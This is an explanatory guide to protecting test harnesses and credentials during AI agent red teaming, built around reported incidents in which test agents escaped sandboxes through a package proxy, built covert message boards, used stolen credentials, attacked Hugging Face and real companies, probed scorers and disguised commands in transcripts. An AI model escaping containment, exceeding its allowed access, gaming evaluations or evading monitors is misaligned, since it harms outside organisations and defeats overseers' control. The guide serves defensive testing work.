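# Protecting tester infrastructure and real credentials during agent red teaming

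## The test harness and the four ways it can do harm

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It reads mail, runs commands, edits files or calls other services, then uses the results to decide what to do next. ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards, similarly defines agent systems as those that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards a goal without constant human intervention. Red teaming an agent means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails before somebody hostile does. Testers rely on software called the harness, which sets up each test, runs the agent, records what it does and scores the result.

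A test harness can itself do harm because it holds working keys, runs unvetted code and often has a route to the internet. Three organisations found this out in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a closed test had got out and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models attacked real organisations from an exercise that its staff believed to be offline. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people over an internet connection its testers had deliberately left on.

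### Two kinds of test

In one kind of test, the agent is the victim. The tester hides an instruction in something the agent will read and checks whether the agent obeys it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants malicious instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, and the agent follows them, for example by sending out its user's private data or by downloading and running a harmful program. Testers can use ready-made suites for this, such as the one documented on UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page, which gives the agent ordinary tasks while some of the data its tools return is hostile.

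Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to look only at an agent's final reply, which may look normal even when the agent has been hijacked. To catch the hijacking, a tester has to record every tool call and result as well as the reply, and this affects what ends up in the logs.

In the other kind of test, the agent is the attacker. This is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden string by any method it can find. Testers often turn off the misuse filters for these exercises because they want to measure the model's full capabilities.

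When the agent is the victim, the danger comes from the payload, which is the attack content the tester supplies, and when the agent is the attacker, it comes from the agent's own commands. But a hijacked agent also carries out an attacker's commands, so even a team that only sends trick emails to an office assistant needs a harness that can withstand hostile commands from the agent.

### The parts of a harness

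The orchestrator is the process that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's request for a tool call, carries it out and returns the result. It needs a credential (a key, token, password or certificate that a service accepts as proof of authority) for the model's API, and more credentials for the services the agent's tools use. When the agent requests a command, the orchestrator passes it to a worker, which is a dedicated container or virtual machine. Untrusted code belongs in the worker, which testers set up as a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach on the host machine and the network. Afterwards a scorer examines what happened, and the harness saves a transcript of the prompts, the model's output, the tool calls and their results.

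UK AISI's open-source framework, Inspect, follows this plan. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a program that stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. According to UK AISI's manual page, *Sandboxing*, the tools, the agent's control code and the scorer keep running in the main process even when a sandbox is on, and only the work that they explicitly hand over runs inside the container. If a scorer executes an agent-written file without handing the job over, the file runs on the tester's machine.

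METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, makes the same separation in its own harness, Hawk, and trusts only one side. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted runner that makes every call to the model through a gateway, and an untrusted sandbox that has neither a model key nor the gateway's address. The runner's network access is open because it has to reach the gateway and install packages.

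The orchestrator has the keys and open network access, the worker runs the untrusted code, and the transcript collects material from both. Moving the worker elsewhere changes little. For example, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* is an add-on for running workers on rented cloud machines, but the Inspect process still runs on the tester's computer.

### An email assistant on a laptop

Suppose a small red team wants to know whether an email and calendar assistant will obey instructions hidden in incoming mail. The tester works from a laptop that holds an API key for the model, a token for the mailbox and a folder of payloads, which are hostile emails, attachments and calendar invitations. The harness delivers one of the emails and asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant fetches them with a mail tool. It can run code, such as a script to unpack an attachment, in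 a container with no network access.

| Part | Where it runs | What it holds | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The laptop | Model API key | The model's API, and usually the whole internet |
| Mail and calendar tools | The laptop, inside the orchestrator | Mailbox token | The mail provider, and through it any address in the world |
| Worker | A container on the laptop | Attachments and the agent's scripts | Nothing, if the network setting is right |
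| Scorer | The laptop | Whatever the agent produced | The same as the orchestrator |
| Transcript | The laptop's disk, later a shared drive | Everything the agent read or printed | Open to anyone with access to the file |

If the assistant obeys the hostile email, the test has produced a useful result, but a fault in the harness is a separate problem. *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, a guide from the testing software company Promptfoo, says a good test should show whether the model made an unsafe choice or the harness failed to enforce a boundary it was supposed to enforce. On this laptop, the harness can fail in four ways.

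A real key can end up in the worker because putting it there is convenient. The unpacking script needs something from the mailbox, so the tester copies the laptop's environment variables into the container or shares the home folder with it, and the mailbox token and the model key go in with everything else. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that sandboxed processes often inherit secrets this way when the task doesn't need them. A hidden instruction can then get the agent to reveal those secrets, even with the network cut off. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team got agents that could not send data out over the network to print secrets in the chat.

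The victims are the tester's employer, who pays for whatever a thief does with the model key, the mailbox's owner, and everyone who has written to that mailbox. The boundary between orchestrator and worker failed. The container may have worked perfectly, since the tester passed the key into it. Promptfoo advises using only synthetic credentials in tests. If a test needs a real one, a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the key to approved requests, can keep the agent from seeing it. Even a worker without keys may reveal who runs it. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and, from a username in the container's network settings, the full name of an employee.

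A payload can also reach an outside service. The container does not prevent this, because the mail tool runs outside it. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the assistant to forward a message to an address that the tester made up, at a domain that may have a real owner. Or the assistant might accept a hostile calendar invitation and add people from the address book, and the mail provider would send each of them a copy with the hidden text intact. If one of them also uses an assistant, the red team is now attacking somebody who never agreed to a test. In these cases the harm falls on outsiders because the limit on egress, the traffic that leaves the test environment, has failed. The test has gone beyond its scope, the set of systems and actions that its permission covers.

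An allowlist, which permits only named destinations, would not have stopped this, because the mail provider has to be on the list and will deliver to anyone. METR acknowledges the same gap in its network rules, which do not stop data from leaving through a permitted host. The email test needs a mail server that delivers only to the team's own test accounts.

Secrets can get into logs without an attacker's help. For example, a mailbox token can expire halfway through a run, causing the mail tool to return an error that includes the failed request and the token. The orchestrator passes the error to the model, which gives the model's provider a copy, and writes it to the transcript, which may end up in a shared drive, a bug report or the appendix of a paper. Leaking an expired token does little harm, but a slow mail server can trigger an error that exposes a live one in the same way. The leak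 can harm the token's owner, perhaps months later, and the transcript can also expose the emails that the assistant read during the run. A harness may have no boundary between a run and its record, because it is built to record everything. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* lists measures such as removing sensitive data before it reaches the log and limiting who may read the log.

Finally, hostile content can run on the laptop itself. The tester may open the wrong attachment in the payload folder. Inspect's "local" mode runs the agent's commands directly in the laptop's file system, and a tester in a hurry might choose it to avoid setting up containers. UK AISI's developer guide *Sandboxes* reserves that mode for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. A shared folder is a less visible route. If the worker can write to the laptop's disk, the agent can alter a start-up file that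 the laptop will later run automatically or, as UK AISI warns, rewrite the test's configuration to give the next run more privileges than the tester intended. Inspect blocks such writable shares unless the tester overrides the block. This failure crosses the boundary around the host machine and harms the tester first. It is the worst of the four because the laptop holds the payloads, the transcripts and both keys, and whoever controls it can cause the other three.

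### What containers, virtual machines and network rules protect

A container is a set of ordinary processes that the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, isolates from other processes. Code in the container calls that kernel directly, so a flaw in the kernel can give that code control of the whole machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualization layer to reach the host.

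Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured the difference by running the same light workload in five products and counting the distinct kinds of request that reached the host's kernel. A container product made 57, and a product built on small, fast virtual machines made 13. The container also reported the host's exact kernel version. But a product's type is only a partial guide to its risk. The researchers checked 14 kernel features that appear in known families of attack. Code in the container could reach 11 of them, and code in a different virtual-machine product could reach 12. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and the study leaves out attacks on the orchestrator, which holds the keys in the email example.

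Configuration matters at least as much. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models told to break out of containers with common set-up mistakes often succeeded. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped its container was still confined.

Network rules limit which addresses the code may contact. They mainly protect outsiders, while a container or virtual machine mainly protects the tester. Network rules don't protect the kernel, and either protection can be present without the other. By default, a Hawk worker has no internet access unless the task specifies it, yet many workers still share the host's kernel. In UK AISI's incident, the virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but the open connection let them act against outsiders.

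An agent can also get around a network rule through a destination the rule permits. OpenAI's models had no direct internet connection but got out through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores software so that test machines don't have to contact public sources. A custom configuration can also remove the restriction. Inspect's default container has no network, but if a tester replaces that default, Docker, the underlying container software, allows outgoing connections unless the new file forbids them. Even a correct setting covers only the machine or process the tester applies it to, so the orchestrator can still go online. For that reason, UK AISI's toolkit treats the choice of tools as a third kind of isolation, separate from the host and the network. In the email example, tool choice matters most because the agent can reach the outside through the mail tool.

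### Why a sentence in the prompt enforces nothing

Testers often tell the model that it is in a simulation and has no internet access. The model may or may not believe this, but the prompt doesn't change the machine's network settings, which determine whether a connection succeeds. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt described an offline environment, but the machines were online and the connections succeeded.

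Falsely telling a model that it is offline can do harm, because the model then has grounds to treat any company it finds as part of the exercise. Accurately telling it which systems are in and out of scope helps, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have kept its models off the internet. But this only works if the model follows what it is told, and red teams are good at persuading models not to. NVIDIA's testers regularly got agents to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. A hijacking test aims to make the model disregard its instructions, so a safeguard that consists of instructions fails if the test succeeds.

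Testers can instead check the machine. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, recommends listing the tools, credentials and outgoing network paths before a run and then testing those paths. For the email assistant, that means trying to reach an outside address from both the container and the orchestrator, where the mail tool runs. Hawk does not yet probe its own sandboxes this way, and METR tells its users to read the final network rules themselves before any run where isolation matters.

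## OpenAI's ExploitGym tests: a shared credential and a package proxy

ExploitGym is a public benchmark of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent must exploit a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI turned off the models' misuse filters, as testers often do for such exercises.

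Agents took control of the package proxy with the help of a credential that many test runs shared. Less than two weeks later, other agents got out through the proxy.

### The intended design

Each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container, and they varied by task. Some containers could read web pages through an internal web cache. The ExploitGym containers could use the network only to install packages, through a package proxy. The proxy was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

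This arrangement seems sensible, since agents need software libraries to do realistic work and a direct connection to public registries would have exposed more. OpenAI also intended most agents to work alone, with no way to contact each other.

### How a package proxy becomes a way out

When a container asks for a package that the package proxy doesn't have, the proxy downloads it from the internet, so the container never makes an outside connection itself. This is safe only while the proxy fetches packages and nothing else. If a flaw lets the caller choose the destination, every container that can reach the proxy can reach the internet through it. Security engineers call this type of flaw server-side request forgery.

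The proxy also stores files, so it can carry messages between runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They found that an agent could create folders in Artifactory's cache using only the permissions it needed to install packages. Artifactory also doesn't separate its users' activity, so agents could see what others were installing. Separate containers therefore isolated the agents much less than OpenAI intended.

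An agent can also use the proxy to harm internal systems, because other machines trust what the proxy serves. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to replace a test image (the packaged software from which a container starts) with its own. OpenAI confirmed that the agent's image reached the cache under the trusted name, but found no evidence that any machine loaded it.

The ExploitGym containers had about the shortest allowlist that lets an agent install software. There was still a risk, as with the mail provider in the email test, in what the permitted service could do for a caller. Other internal services pose the same risk. OpenAI's web cache was meant to give some runs controlled access to web content, but in May agents used it to send requests that created a repository on Hugging Face.

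### What a shared credential takes away

Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, which determined what they were allowed to do but couldn't identify which run was acting. An investigator who finds a suspicious entry under a shared account has to check other records, usually the transcripts, to learn which agent was responsible. Revoking the credential to stop one agent also cuts off every other run that uses it.

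Sharing a credential also widens the damage from any flaw that raises its privileges, because every run has the credential needed to start the attack. On 26 June, according to OpenAI, agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens and obtained an administrator's token. The month before, agents had started leaving each other messages without using any flaw, because the shared credential already allowed them to write files.

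A separate credential for each run would let testers trace an action to an agent and cut off that agent's access, but it wouldn't have fixed the flaw in Artifactory.

### Warnings in May and June

The first signs came from training runs on ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had sent requests to the internet through Artifactory.

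An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know the board existed or understand what it meant.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used their new administrator access to create two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. Three days later they were running their own code on the Artifactory server.

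OpenAI had a clear chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search across a network for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. This was plausibly because a hacking test produces hacking traffic by design, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere can look normal. Responders can distinguish expected test traffic from a real intrusion only if they know which machines the test is allowed to touch.

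The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. While investigating the outage the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the agents' code on the server. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI brought a new Artifactory server online early on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed token route, limited the kinds of requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, when the new server had been running for less than 47 hours.

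The repair closed the known path to administrator rights, but the containers still shared a complex, internet-connected server that had other flaws. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's later release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. After patching a vulnerability that an agent has just used, testers should expect the agent to look for another.

Removing the shared credential didn't restore attribution either. The new server accepted some requests with no credential, and OpenAI reports that agents used them to rebuild their message board. Such requests are even harder to trace than those made through a shared account. To find out how much of the activity their data covered, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

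Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the internal research model had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels.

On 9 July two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines hosting them. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound firewall rules blocked the connection as intended, but the agent got out through Artifactory instead.

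### Other people's keys

Once an agent is online, it can find real credentials, so the usual advice to put only synthetic ones in a test no longer offers protection. On 9 July agents found a login in a public archive of pasted text. It belonged to a user of a software storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents used the account to store attack files and data. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. All of them allowed changes to the owners' accounts, and the agent posted them on the message board for others to use.

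The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login, and used it as their base for the attack. Modal's own platform remained secure. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that agents had used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The owners had exposed these credentials by mistake, which did not give OpenAI permission to use them in a test.

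On 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. A flaw in the system that processes datasets made it return its own secrets, and later that day agents used a second flaw to run commands. OpenAI reports that in less than 13 hours they went from one processing worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

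### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used.

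Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators reconstructed them from logs on the outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Most of the harm therefore fell on Hugging Face itself, which lost secrets and source code and had to investigate and rebuild.

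In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Any red team could face the same problem, and can prepare by choosing and installing such a model in advance.

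OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after the attack ended. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, its monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and while investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

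### Unsolvable tasks

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the benchmark, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That is strong evidence that agents looked for help when they were stuck. An unsolved task may be very hard, or it may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the vulnerability that the task specifies.

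The agents were instructed to use only that vulnerability and warned that other methods would fail. An agent with an impossible task therefore had no legitimate way to succeed, and OpenAI's training had rewarded persistence. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face thought they had come to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to compute the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags for full marks, and the attack gained them nothing. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answer keys better would not have removed the agents' reason for the attack.

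The reviewers' evidence on this is extensive but hard to check. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. No person could read that much in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

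Testers can reduce this pressure with little effort. Before a run, they can confirm that each task has a solution and set aside those that don't. They can also set up the harness to accept "this task is impossible" as a valid answer and to cap the time spent on any one task, although a test of maximum capability needs long runs. Removing every task that no model has solved would be a mistake, because testers can use those tasks to see when a new model has improved.

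### What production prompts changed

OpenAI's products include instructions and controls that the ExploitGym runs lacked. After the incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

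That is a large effect for a change that takes little effort, and testers who leave out such instructions should have a reason. But the instructions only make the behavior less frequent, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents. If a hundredfold fall had applied evenly to the 700 or so that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. Those seven would have had far fewer collaborators and might have achieved much less. But according to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found both the working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so a harness has to contain every agent that attacks.

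### The clean-up

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut off outgoing traffic from the research containers and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

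Deleting the accounts would not have been enough, because anyone who held the signing keys that earlier agents had left in the cache could still create new administrator credentials. A day earlier, agents in a separate run had used those keys to regain administrator access.

### Testing the new controls against the sequence

OpenAI based its plan largely on its own analysis. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI and checked key findings, but the review by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the safeguards or the planned fixes. Readers can still roughly test each control against the dated record.

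OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. That rule would have done little to prevent the escape to the internet, because the agents that broke out of their containers on 9 July were still inside virtual machines when one got online through Artifactory. On 19 July, agents used a kernel flaw to take over a host, but they started from an Artifactory container. A rule that covers only the agent's sandbox would have missed that container, so supporting services need the same isolation.

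Two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, protect against a mistake or break-in at either layer. In July the existing outbound rule blocked a direct connection, but traffic still got out through Artifactory, and a second layer that also trusted Artifactory would have let it through. OpenAI's more important change is to ban high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can contact. If this ban had been in place and worked as intended, it would have stopped the agents on 8 July.

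Its weak point is the exception for a cached internet service, which high-risk workloads may still use when a task needs it. Some other workloads may fetch live pages through the service. After what agents did with the web cache in May, OpenAI needs to show that this service can't pass on an agent's messages or changes to outside sites.

Agents must also be unable to change the network rules. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. These controls address that failure, provided that agents can't obtain the credentials used to administer them. The agents had also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

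OpenAI is extending automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. In the most severe cases, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the run if they can't. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a host machine. The first of these events was at 14:43, so a one-hour limit would have prevented both.

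After the 27 June alert, responders understood what the agents were doing and still let the run continue. A default of pausing would have forced a different decision only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The alert came from a network monitoring tool, but the 30-minute rule applies to alerts from the monitors that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI is still writing the severity rules for other security signals.

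OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident and then tested them on it. The records that monitors read may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made one command appear in place of another. These were small, obvious experiments, and the steps that set them up remained visible. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding. Network logs collected outside the agent's machine would provide a separate check.

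The last control is a tool, still in development, that can halt every run of a given task or type of agent. It needs to halt them all because any agents left running can continue an attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once for reasons the reviewers don't know. Activity fell sharply, but the agents still running joined Hugging Face's private network that evening and downloaded its source code shortly after midnight.

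## Tests hosted by Irregular: internet access nobody knew was on

In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, the agents already had internet access, though neither company knew. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break into a package proxy to get online. Irregular is a security company that runs hacking exercises for several leading AI developers. It writes most of the exercises itself, because models may have memorised the solutions to public ones, and sets some of them in simulated networks that the agent has to explore before it attacks.

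Irregular set up the machines and their network. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and put no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic blames the mismatch between the prompt and the network on a misunderstanding between the two companies. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and mentioned time pressure. Irregular corrected the error the same day.

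Any contractor-hosted test can fail this way, because the people who write the prompt can't see the network and the people who run the network may never compare it with the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the mistake by checking every path to the internet before the runs or watching the logs during them.

### Four exercises, seven runs

Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It told Irregular and the affected organisations about them on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed an intrusion.

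The search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

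| Model | Runs | Way onto the internet | Worst result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Directly from its container | Took user data from a real company and deleted an account | The company's site stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials it found in the exercise | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Through the machines it was attacking | Broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
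| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The same path as the research model | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine | The model used up its token budget |

Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions and failed. It then searched more widely, found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. It made the same mistake with the same company in three other runs. Across the four runs, it took application and infrastructure credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It also came across accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had already been there.

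The Mythos 5 exercise included a document with instructions for a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional staff to install it. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

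PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. The model had not targeted this company and had no information about it beforehand. Anyone can install a package from a public registry, so the model could not control who was harmed once the package was uploaded.

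A setting in the exercise shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 targets on the real internet looking for it, and mistook the machines it found for other competitors' targets. It used basic techniques to break into one company's application. Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to give up, but an error in Anthropic's harness had disabled the command for doing so. By the time it had tried seven more times, it had taken over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

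Three of the four models turned to outside systems only after they had failed to break their target or could no longer reach it. In the ExploitGym runs, too, models got stuck before turning to outside systems.

### Other developers, same contractor

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the same environment had affected OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the fictional target's name matched a real domain. It says a model exploited a basic weakness in the website there, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular has not identified damage beyond that site's own data.

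Meta's case became public a few days later, when Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another business and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to EconoTimes, the test took place in early July, the model altered a website's database, and Meta's security team later reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

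Naming the contractor did not settle the matter for US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), whose letter to Meta's chief executive questioned the company's own containment, its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens, and how it decides to test models with weaker safeguards. Those are fair questions to ask a customer, because Meta chose to run its model without the usual protections, which was safe only if somebody had confirmed that the network was closed.

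Google's case was the last of the four to become public. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. Yet as of 7 August, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

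The known cases date from January to July. For roughly half a year, four well-resourced customers and a specialist contractor ran offensive tests, at least intermittently, on machines that could reach the internet, and none of them noticed. The contractor learned of the problem from a customer. Developers who use the same contractor are exposed to the same mistakes, so each needs its own way to check.

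### Probing every way out

Anthropic's models got online by three routes, although Irregular describes a single issue. Opus 4.7's container had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. The other two models went through the target machines, which were online even though the agent was supposed to have no internet access of its own.

This matters for the design of a check. A tester who tried a single outside connection from the agent's container would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 exercise and might well have missed it in the other three. The agent's job in these exercises is to take over more machines, so the tester has to probe from every machine that the agent could end up controlling. A sound procedure looks like this:

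1. List every machine in the exercise, including gateways and targets, and every credential that an agent could find there.
2. From each machine, try to reach a server that the tester owns on the public internet. Try it by name and by numerical address, because a network that refuses to look up outside names may still carry traffic to an address. Try both versions of the internet protocol, since firewall rules often cover only one. Repeat the attempt through each proxy and with each credential.
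3. Run the same probe from a machine that should be online. If that one fails too, the probe is broken and the silence from the exercise machines proves nothing.
4. Start the run only if every probe from inside fails and the outside one succeeds.
5. Keep probing while the run lasts.

Using a server the tester owns keeps the probe from bothering outsiders, and the server's log provides a second record of anything that gets through.

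The last step matters because the test environment can change during a run. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a machine to restart, somebody to edit a firewall rule for another project, or the agent itself to change a setting. An agent that controls a machine can also interfere with a probe on it, so the tester needs network logs from outside that machine as well.

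Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the keys must stay outside the environment. Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, by studying the configuration and then trying to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, and the escape attempt runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

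A trial of this kind can reveal routes that no script covers, such as a working credential in a document written as background material. But a failed escape attempt is weaker evidence of isolation than a failed connection in a scripted check, because Anthropic's partners may run an exercise thousands of times, and one of those runs may expose a route the trial missed. Testers need both checks, and the scripted one takes little enough effort to run every time.

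### Names that can't belong to anyone

*Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't match a real company or website. In this case, they learned only later that the name matched a real domain. Even a careful check can go out of date, because anyone can later register an unregistered domain.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, has reserved some domain endings for testing and documentation, including .test, .example and .invalid, so nobody can register a name under them. If the fictional company's site is at a .test address and the test network turns out to have internet access, a public name server will answer that the address doesn't exist.

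A reserved domain protects only the address, though. An agent that gets nowhere with a .test address could still search for the company's name. Opus 4.7 looked for anything that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The fictional name and its close variants therefore need to return no search results.

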